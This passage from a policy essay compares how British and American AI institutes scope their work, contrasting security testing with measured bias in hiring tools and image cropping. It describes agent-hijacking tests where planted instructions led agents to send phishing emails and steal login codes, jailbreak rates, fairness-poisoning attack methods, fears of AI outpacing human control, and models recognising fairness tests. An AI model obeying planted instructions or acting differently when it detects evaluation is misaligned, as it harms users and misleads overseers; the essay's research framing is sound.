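How much an institution should spend on a risk depends on what it can do about the risk as well as on how grave the risk is. Saeri and colleagues suggest that competition policy and labour protections are better suited to dealing with concentrated power than the work of developers' safety teams, though they did not ask which risks would be easiest to reduce. The institute can test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, but it has no comparable test for whether the model will cause unemployment in 2029. This is a good reason to leave several of the gravest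 risks to other parts of government.

Testers can measure bias cheaply, so the case for leaving it out has to rest on severity. The study's findings on severity are mixed. Experts gave all 24 risks, including discrimination, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with practical measures. But one expert on discrimination assigned 70 points to substantial harm, 30 to severe harm and none to catastrophe. On the study's scale, substantial harm includes institutionalised discrimination, and severe harm includes conditions like apartheid.

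That expert thought serious harm was certain and the chance of catastrophe negligible. Whether a government should put such a risk ahead of one with a 20% chance of catastrophe depends on how much weight it gives the worst case. Most discrimination involves no opponent looking for the worst case, so the average harm may be the better guide.

Severity also doesn't explain some of what the institute studies. Images of child sexual abuse do terrible harm, but the case for working on them has never rested on a risk of mass deaths. They are crimes, with offenders the police can pursue. The remit seems to combine two separate standards, extreme danger and deliberate crime. Discrimination in hiring is also illegal in Britain, but bias in an automated system usually meets neither standard.

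TechTarget suggests a more practical explanation: policymakers favour risks that fit existing security institutions because they can more easily identify those risks and decide who is responsible for them. Britain already had a Home Office, a defence laboratory and a National Cyber Security Centre for the institute to work with.

The institute's resources are also less scarce than the argument implies. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Five people working on bias would be about 5% of the staff, so scarcity hardly justifies having no such team, though it can justify keeping one small.

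### Access without legal powers

In autumn 2025 the institute seemed to move closer to the intelligence agencies when Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, his appointment appeared to cement the focus on national security.

A year later, critics were more concerned about the institute's powers than its name. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the institute highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But they point out that it can't legally compel companies to share models, so it relies on their goodwill.

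That goodwill had already come into question. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said the government would consider regulation to force testing if necessary, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

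On 7 September, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that the meeting it had requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. By October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

If companies can refuse any request, the institute has a reason to ask only for tests that they also want. A developer gains from learning privately that its model helps people make weapons, because it can strengthen the safeguards before release. By contrast, evidence that the model discriminates could help applicants rejected by the developer's customers to sue them. There is no public evidence that this incentive shaped the institute's remit, but a legal right to test models would make a wider remit easier to carry out.

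### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, mainly about a risk with no human attacker. The institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

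They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable successor, which then does the same. Inc. Russia (2026) reports some of the letter's evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work by AI agents every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

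The danger exists even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give some of the checking to other AI systems. Any errors those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models.

This evidence is weaker than the audit of a hiring assistant. The directors acknowledged that they didn't know when or how much progress would speed up, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow it. Much of their data came from the developers' own estimates, and outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's assessment of who did most of the work on its research. The institute was still right to raise the risk, because the harm could be very large and waiting for proof might leave no time to act. But in doing so it gave more weight to how severe the risk was than to how well it could be tested, so it can't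 consistently exclude bias for being hard to measure.

Burnham responded by seeking an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
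- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors"

Only the last of these mentions an attacker. Burnham called the proposed agreement a compact "on AI safety", 21 months after Kyle had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

The institute's own role is to propose voluntary standards. According to Inc. Russia, it planned to publish drafts within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. A developer could meet all three standards with a model that ranks women below men, unless the one on risk management covers discrimination.

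## The US institute and its "demonstrable risks"

In June 2025, four months after Britain did the same, the US government dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new list of tasks doesn't mention discrimination. Yet by the end of September CAISI had measured political bias in Chinese models and published the results as a security matter.

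### A new name and a new list of tasks

The old institute presented its work as safety research. In August 2024 it agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to study their models, and its director, Elizabeth Kelly, called safety "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation", according to NIST. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute faced deep cuts by February 2025, although Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing.

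Lutnick announced the change on 3 June in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be industry's main contact in the government and would make voluntary testing agreements with developers. It would evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

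The Department of Commerce also told CAISI to examine adversaries' AI systems for security flaws, backdoors (hidden ways in) and "malign foreign influence". Other tasks were closer to trade policy. CAISI was to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness, and wrote that "language is never neutral" in AI governance. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute as continuing its core mission under a new name. Both are partly right, since CAISI kept testing models but now also had commercial and diplomatic tasks.

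### What does "demonstrable" require?

The Department of Commerce doesn't define "demonstrable". The word could mean that the harm has already happened and been measured. Discrimination by automated systems meets that standard, because auditors have measured it in real products, but a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help doesn't, because it is only predicted.

The department more likely means that a tester can show, before any harm occurs, that a model has a dangerous ability. This works well for cyber-attacks. In one test that CAISI uses, the model has to build a working attack on a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine. A criminal would have to do much the same thing, so success is direct evidence of the ability.

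Tests in biology are less direct, because testers can't let a volunteer make a weapon. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, includes a set of sensitive biological questions. CAISI scores whether the model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A model that described an unworkable procedure would therefore score as badly as one that described a workable one in the same detail. Even if the answer is correct, an attack requires someone who wants to carry it out, can get the materials and can do the laboratory work.

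CAISI designed those questions to test a model's safeguards, and it may have stronger evidence that it can't publish. But even the British institute's evidence that models help novices in the laboratory covers only one of the conditions for an attack. By contrast, the lower ranking measured in an audit of a hiring assistant is the harm itself, or very close to it.

Discrimination is demonstrable in either sense, so it is excluded by the department's other condition, that the capabilities may pose risks to national security. A biological attack could kill a very large number of people, which is a good reason to study it on weaker evidence. But that reason is based on the severity of the harm, and calling the risk "demonstrable" makes it sound as if it were based on the evidence.

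The word "demonstrable" may do more to exclude loss of control. Peter Kyle said that Britain's institute would still study risks from the models themselves, but Lutnick's statement doesn't mention the possibility of an American model acting against its developer's wishes.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI published its results for DeepSeek on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built the others with universities and other agencies and kept them private.

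The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of the 13 benchmarks that measured performance. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average. These results are more relevant to competition between the two countries than to security.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, its name for prompt injection through material that an agent reads. In the version it described in 2026, the agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers hide instructions in this material and check whether the agent carries them out. They choose the attack that works best against each model on practice cases, then measure its success on new ones. This is closer to what a real attacker would do than using the same attack on every model.

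In the 2025 evaluation, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to steal two-step login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

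When CAISI tested the models on overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. This is good evidence about attackers who copy a known trick, but weaker evidence about determined ones, since the British institute's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

CAISI then measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's views. According to the technology news site iHLS, it used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. In a later evaluation, CAISI explained its score as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with in each answer. For example, if evaluators had listed four talking points for a question and the model agreed with one, the answer would score 25%.

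Overall, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models. Ticong gives separate figures for V3.1 in each language:

| Test | DeepSeek | American models | Is there an attacker in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing login codes after a hijacking | 37% (R1) | 4% | Yes, whoever planted the instructions |
| Answering malicious requests after a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% | Yes, the user |
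| Repeating party narratives in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% | No |
| Repeating party narratives in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% | No |

An American who asked V3.1 about Chinese politics in English would have gotten slightly more propaganda than from an American chatbot. The difference was much larger for someone who asked in Chinese.

The scores also depend on which questions and talking points the evaluators choose. By December 2025 CAISI had enlarged both lists. On the new lists, answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI warned against comparing these scores directly with those in the DeepSeek report.

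### A test of bias in a security evaluation

In the hijacking and jailbreak tests, someone tries to make the model misbehave, whereas in the test of narratives, the evaluator asks an ordinary question and checks whether the answer is slanted. This tests for bias, so someone has to decide which accounts of history and politics are misleading. The decision is easy if a model denies that soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in 1989, but much harder if the question is about the status of Taiwan.

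The test entered a security evaluation because the US government regards China as an adversary. Officials were doing similar work before the evaluation. The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters report from July 2025, describes how the State and Commerce Departments asked Chinese models standard lists of questions and scored how closely they followed the party line.

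A threat model for this could easily name the Chinese government as the attacker, since it wants foreigners to believe its version of events and has power over the companies that make the models. But the test would fail the ACM CCS rule that experiments must match the threat model, because it would give the same score if the government had done nothing.

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded copies, so the slant couldn't have come from a filter on DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek may have trained its models to follow the party line, or the models may have picked it up from their training text.

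American models appear to have learned some Chinese state messaging from their training data. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that included a case study of China's media. The researchers found more than three million Chinese-language documents of interest in CulturaX, a public collection of training data, and several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. In 2025, a Washington research group found signs of bias towards the Chinese Communist Party in five popular chatbots, including American ones. Several gave sanitised accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, according to press coverage collected in the American Security Project's *ASP Report on CCP Propaganda in U.S. AI Responses*.

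CAISI also found Chinese Communist Party narratives in the American models it tested, at a rate of 2–3%, but used that rate as the baseline for judging DeepSeek. The Department of Commerce had asked it to look for foreign influence only in "adversaries' AI systems", though an American chatbot that repeats the same false claim misleads its users just as badly.

A defender of the test can reply that a government with power over a developer can change what its model tells people. Bias from old training data is unlikely to shift suddenly, whereas a government could order new answers the week before an invasion. This is a serious reason to treat DeepSeek differently from an American company, but the evidence for it comes from Chinese law and DeepSeek's relations with the state, and the test score adds little to that evidence.

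Political bias can also cause an ordinary security flaw. According to FDD (2025), an American think tank, the security company CrowdStrike published a study in November 2025 suggesting that DeepSeek's models were prone to write flawed code when a request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minorities. Flawed code may let an attacker into any system that uses it. Researchers can test for this with an audit study that changes only the sensitive words. Including such a test would have linked CAISI's examination of political bias much more clearly to security.

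The evaluation was also useful to politicians. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the evaluation would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices. Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates". Hartford, who defends open models, called it a political "hit piece" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware.

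NIST's summary reports no backdoors, but the hijacking results don't depend on backdoors. A model that follows a stranger's instructions is a risk to the people who use it, whoever built it. Later reports also weaken the charge that CAISI sets out to make Chinese models look bad. In May 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later it reported that none of its public hijacking attacks had worked on GLM-5.2. Attack tests can produce results that the tester's government may not welcome, which is a point in the tests' favour.

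### Is a narrow scope politically neutral?

One argument for a narrow scope is that it keeps disputed values out of security research. American policy in 2025 is hard to reconcile with that argument, because the government removed one idea of bias from its technical work and added another.

In March 2025, before the renaming, NIST sent a revised agreement to the companies, universities and other organisations that did research with the institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. It asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". NIST also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing where content comes from. The administration said it wanted to rid AI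 development of ideological bias and "engineered social agendas", Biometric Update reported.

In July Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots show partisan bias, which the order defines as diversity, equity and inclusion, critical race theory and "transgenderism", according to Michigan Public (2025). Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, and the government would deal only with AI that pursued "truth, fairness and strict impartiality".

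The administration therefore presents both measures as a return to neutrality. If developers built their own politics into models in the name of fairness, removing those politics corrects a bias. A more modest justification for the order is that the government is a customer, officials who use a chatbot need accurate answers, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else.

Evaluators can test some kinds of political impartiality without taking sides. They could ask a model for the best cases for and against a tax cut, then compare the two answers for length, accuracy and willingness to help. Developers also run their own tests. Anthropic reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's evaluation of even-handedness, according to Fortune.

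But the order's definition of bias, as Michigan Public describes it, consists of three targets of the American right. A chatbot that slanted its answers to the right would not meet that definition, although a paired test would detect a slant in either direction. The choice of which slant counted as bias was political.

If a federal agency bought the hypothetical hiring assistant, the applicant's hidden line of white text would be agent hijacking, which CAISI tests for. But if the assistant ranked women below men, neither CAISI's list of tasks nor the order's definition of bias would clearly cover the problem. A developer who adjusted the model to close the gap might worry that an official would call the adjustment an ideological agenda.

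A supporter of the narrow scope can fairly reply that the government didn't keep to it here. Neither the revised agreement nor the order names an attacker, and an institute that kept strictly to the scope would have dropped ideological bias along with fairness. The original argument still holds for an individual researcher who reports a jailbreak, but it doesn't show that an institution with "security" tasks is neutral, because officials still choose whose influence counts as malign and which measured harms to leave out.

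### CAISI's role in 2026

Two of CAISI's 2026 reports are closer to the strict rule. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capabilities and cost, and its report on GLM-5.2 covers capabilities, security and safeguards. Neither report has a section on party narratives, and neither explains why.

CAISI has also taken on more work on how people use AI. In February it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, including how to secure them and establish their identity, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. In March it agreed to help federal agencies assess AI tools before and after adopting them. Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, lists security, reliability and fitness for an agency's tasks among the things they will measure. An agency could test a hiring tool for discrimination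 as part of judging its fitness, but the announcement doesn't require this.

In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models whose developers had reduced or removed the safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where outsiders can't check the results. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for innovation without guardrails.

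The same month, NIST removed "safety" from the name of its research consortium, which had grown to about 280 members (FedScoop). NIST said the new name reflected the group's wider goals and that its six task groups would focus on measuring and evaluating AI (The National, 2026). The government was therefore avoiding the word "safety" while expanding tests that many researchers would call safety work.

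CAISI had little influence over what the government did with its results, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as sidelined. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. CAISI had only a peripheral role when the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Its funding for the year was about $15 million, roughly a sixth of the British institute's. Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, but the report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, so the ban was either short or incomplete.

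In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment.

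A Senate bill introduced in February would require NIST to develop standards for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. That would restore some of the work NIST removed from its partners' agreement in 2025. Neither news report mentions a provision to restore the work on fairness.

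## Bias in hiring tools and image cropping: measured without an attacker

The British and American institutes both left discrimination out of their new remits, although it is one of the easier AI harms to measure. For decades economists have tested employers for discrimination, and computer scientists now use the same method on language models.

### How an audit study works

An auditor who suspects that the hypothetical hiring assistant treats women worse than men could proceed like this:

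1. Write a set of realistic CVs and make a copy of each.
2. Put a man's name on one copy and a woman's name on the other, and change nothing else.
3. Submit both copies for the same job, in separate sessions, and record whether the assistant selects each one.
4. Repeat this with many CVs, names and jobs, so that no single odd name decides the result.
5. Compare how often the assistant selects the men and the women.

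The assistant selects both copies or neither in most pairs, so only the remaining pairs can show whether names matter. If names make no difference, it should select the man's copy in about half of those. If it selects the man's copy in 70 out of 100, chance is a very poor explanation.

The method shows only that the name changes the decision, not who made the assistant biased or whether anyone meant to. The auditor doesn't need to know those things to measure the bias.

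Bertrand and Mullainathan made the method famous with a 2004 study of how employers in Boston and Chicago responded to invented CVs. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the CVs in that study with names typical of White Americans got 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of Black Americans. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters reported a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies, and found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points.

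### The four-fifths guideline

Employers usually have records of real applicants instead of matched pairs. Suppose a screening tool selects 60 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.6. US agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact" under a guideline in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), so this tool would fall short of the threshold. Raghavan and Kim point out that many developers have adopted the same ratio to measure whether their models comply with the law.

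The ratio is easy to calculate but crude. It ignores the number of applicants. A tool that selects six of ten men and four of ten women falls below 0.8, though chance could easily explain that gap. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap as large as 60 to 36 would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of two percentage points gives a ratio of 0.67 if the rates are 6% and 4%, but 0.96 if they are 52% and 50%.

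The ratio doesn't explain the gap either. A tool that never sees an applicant's sex might reject people who have taken time out of work, and more women than men may have done so. A name-swapping audit would miss this, because both copies of a CV would show the same time out of work. US law then requires the employer to show that the selection procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

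The guideline may not last. On 16 October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw its guidance on adverse impact. It planned for the rule to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Employers could still be liable for unequal effects, because that liability comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

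### Audits of language models

In a 2024 audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that convert CVs and job descriptions into lists of numbers, so that software can rank the CVs by how closely they match a job. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85.1% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11.1%.

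Results differ for newer chatbots. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Each model was told to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

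The test used 24,024 pairs per model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose just one of the two names in 1,396 pairs, picking the White name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, a wider gap than Kline and colleagues had found among human recruiters.

Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points, and the other four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

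Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when trying to make models behave well, though the experiment doesn't test this. They consider a preference in either direction unfair. A company that relied on the 2023 result would be correcting for the wrong bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less. They sent five models 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and medical emergencies, again changing only the names. Before collecting any data, they chose their main test and planned 36 comparisons. None remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

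They also tested whether their method could detect bias by planting artificial disparities of known size in the rankings. It reliably recovered the larger disparities but not the smallest. This test is equivalent to giving an attacker unlimited freedom to see whether an attack on an image classifier works at all. It makes a failure to find bias much more informative, though a bias too small for the method to detect could still exist.

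The auditors' choices affected the results about as much as the candidates' names did. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an advantage roughly as large as any effect of race.

When four applications differed only in the name, the models ranked all four as equal every time. When the researchers later asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also gave ties when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties between names don't by themselves show cheating. To hide the purpose, the researchers mixed strong and weak candidates and varied which names went with which candidates. The models then volunteered that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

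Other audits still find bias against minorities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several with conflicting results. In one, which used 750,000 prompts, models favoured names typical of White women. In another, models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, so a model that shows no bias by name may still be biased by how somebody writes.

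A supporter of the narrow scope could fairly say that a bias measurement is less conclusive than an attack. One altered picture refutes a claim that a classifier is robust, whereas a claim about average bias requires thousands of applications and some statistics. But further tests can resolve disagreements about the measurement. Vohra and Ravikiran released their prompts, code and raw responses, so a critic who thinks the order of the candidates caused a result can change the order and rerun the test.

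### The case against Workday

These audits tested general-purpose models, not the products that employers buy. The main legal test of such a product is *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit against a company whose software handles job applications for many large employers.

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its tools and got none of them, and that some rejections came within hours. Workday denies the claims. It told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its customers make the hiring decisions and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits".

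The case doesn't depend on anyone having meant to discriminate. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those about unequal effects, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the applicants are trying to show that the tools produce significantly worse outcomes for protected groups. The applicants also allege that the software uses indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. If so, the software could disadvantage disabled people even if Workday's statement about protected traits is true.

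In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*), a group that could include millions of people. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up an existing group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. It argued that each customer sets up the software differently, that employers decide for themselves, and that nobody has shown that the tools assessed most of the applications (Infobae, 2026, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*). Lin has scheduled a hearing for March 2027. By mid-November no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

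Workday's argument points to a real difficulty with auditing products. A tester can't assume that results from one employer's settings hold for another's. But an auditor with access could run the same pairs of CVs through fifty customers' settings and measure how much the results vary. Outsiders don't have that access, and applicants get it only if a court orders it.

### Twitter's bounty for bias

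In 2021 Twitter used a bug bounty, a method from computer security, to try to get outsiders to find bias. This followed a post the previous year by Colin Madland, a white PhD student, who said that Twitter's image previews favoured his face over a Black colleague's. After his post, users ran their own tests on people of different races, sexes and ages (Tech Brew, 2021).

Twitter cropped pictures with a saliency model, which it had trained on records of people's eye movements to predict where people will look first. After the complaints, Twitter's researchers studied the model and found that it favoured white faces and women's faces, though a news report at skimmth.is describes the bias as very mild. In May 2021 the company said it was moving away from this way of cropping.

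On 30 July Twitter gave the public the code and offered prizes for demonstrating harm. It scored entries on the type of harm, then on how much damage it did, how many users it affected and how likely it was. Entrants could also earn points for justifying their method and explaining it clearly. The rules covered unintended as well as deliberate harm. A normal bounty rates a flaw by what an attacker could do with it, which would have been little help here. According to the IAPP's *Twitter launches algorithmic bias detection challenge*, the judges considered both quantitative and qualitative methods, and first place was worth $3,500.

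Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty. He generated realistic faces with a program called StyleGAN2 and varied their skin colour, slimness and how feminine they looked. He then ran the variants through Twitter's model to see which it ranked higher, as described in *Twitter photo cropping algorithm ai bias bug bounty results*, a copy of an article from The Verge. Younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine faces did better. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* adds that his tool could adjust a face to make it more likely to be kept in the crop.

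This is close to how attackers make adversarial examples, but Kulynych changed features that people recognize, such as skin tone. A company can learn only that its model is fragile from a pattern of altered pixels, but if a face scores higher as its skin gets lighter, the company can see that the model disadvantages people with darker skin.

Other entrants found harms that an audit by race and sex would have missed. One used memes in two languages to show that the model favored Latin script over Arabic, and another found that it favored emoji with lighter skin, according to 9to5Mac. This is an advantage of a bounty over an audit, because an auditor must decide beforehand which trait to vary.

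Twitter linked to the winners' code and concluded, in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, that the biases were in the core model, which had often learned them from its training data. It invited others to reuse its scoring rules. But Twitter had already decided to stop using the model, so the bounty couldn't show whether a company would act on such reports about a product it wanted to keep. AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment's openness but thought it fell far short of dealing with the harm.

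The bounty answers part of the argument for excluding such reports, as OpenAI and Google do. Outsiders produced findings that judges could compare, and the company had a specific remedy, which was to stop using the model. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, told Tech Brew that the hardest task was writing a rubric for harms and biases. Twitter's rubric had to cover only one model with one function. A rubric for a chatbot, which does thousands of different things, would be much harder to write.

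### Public red-teaming at DEF CON

In August 2023, DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, hosted a public red-teaming event in which 2,244 people tried to make eight language models fail. They had more than 17,000 conversations with the models, and the challenges covered bias and misinformation as well as conventional security.

The bias findings were valid evidence of what a model could write. If a participant got a model to write that women make worse engineers, the transcript proved that it could. The organisers' later report noted that some of the most successful techniques, such as asking a model to play a role, closely resembled ordinary use. People with no hostile aim could therefore get similar answers.

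The event couldn't show how often a model treats one group worse than another, because participants chose their own wording and had a reason to stop once they succeeded. To turn such a transcript into evidence of discrimination, someone would have to make the same request about men and repeat both versions many times, as in an audit study. The number of successes also depends on participants' skill and patience, so a model with fewer recorded failures isn't necessarily fairer.

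Michael Feffer and colleagues raised broader doubts in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), which reviewed red-teaming exercises in industry and the research on them. They found no agreement on what red-teaming involves. Exercises differed in their purpose, the version of the system tested, the testers and their resources, and what the developer did with the results. If a company announces only that it has red-teamed its model, the public learns very little. Feffer and colleagues see some value in the practice but think that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that look protective but don't protect anyone.

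Their criticism applies to red-teaming for attacks as much as to red-teaming for bias, and naming an attacker wouldn't fix the problem. A red-teaming report would be more useful if it gave the number of testers, the time they had, what they tried and how often each attempt worked.

### Attacks that make a model unfair

Some researchers study bias that an attacker causes on purpose. Like the dishonest employee in the earlier loan example, the attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. The researchers can state the attacker's problem as a formula:

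choose P to maximise gap(f), where f is the model that results from training on D and P together.

Here D is the honest training data, P is a small set of false records, and gap(f) is the difference in how the finished model treats two groups. A limit on the size of P, such as one record in a hundred, works like the limit on pixel changes in image attacks. The attacker must predict how each false record will affect the finished model, which is hard because the model learns from all the records together. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), David Solans and colleagues used gradients to adjust the false records step by step in the direction that widened the gap.

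Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues tried another approach in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (2021). They placed false training records close to chosen real ones, so that the model learned the wrong answer for similar people. An attacker could do this to the hiring assistant by adding made-up records of well-qualified women who failed in the job.

Hongyan Chang and colleagues found in 2020 that some methods of training models to be fairer also made them easier to poison. These methods give extra weight to a group with few records, so each false record an attacker adds to that group also has more influence.

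This work has a complete threat model and would be in scope at a security conference. As with the two loan papers, a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether or not there is an attacker, but the remedy is different.

Discrimination by a model may also be less likely to come from an attacker than to arise without one. These attacks are experiments, and the search of incident databases described earlier found no case of someone poisoning a model to make it discriminate. An institution that accepts bias research only when it involves an attacker would be studying the less common source of the harm.

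### Which measure of fairness?

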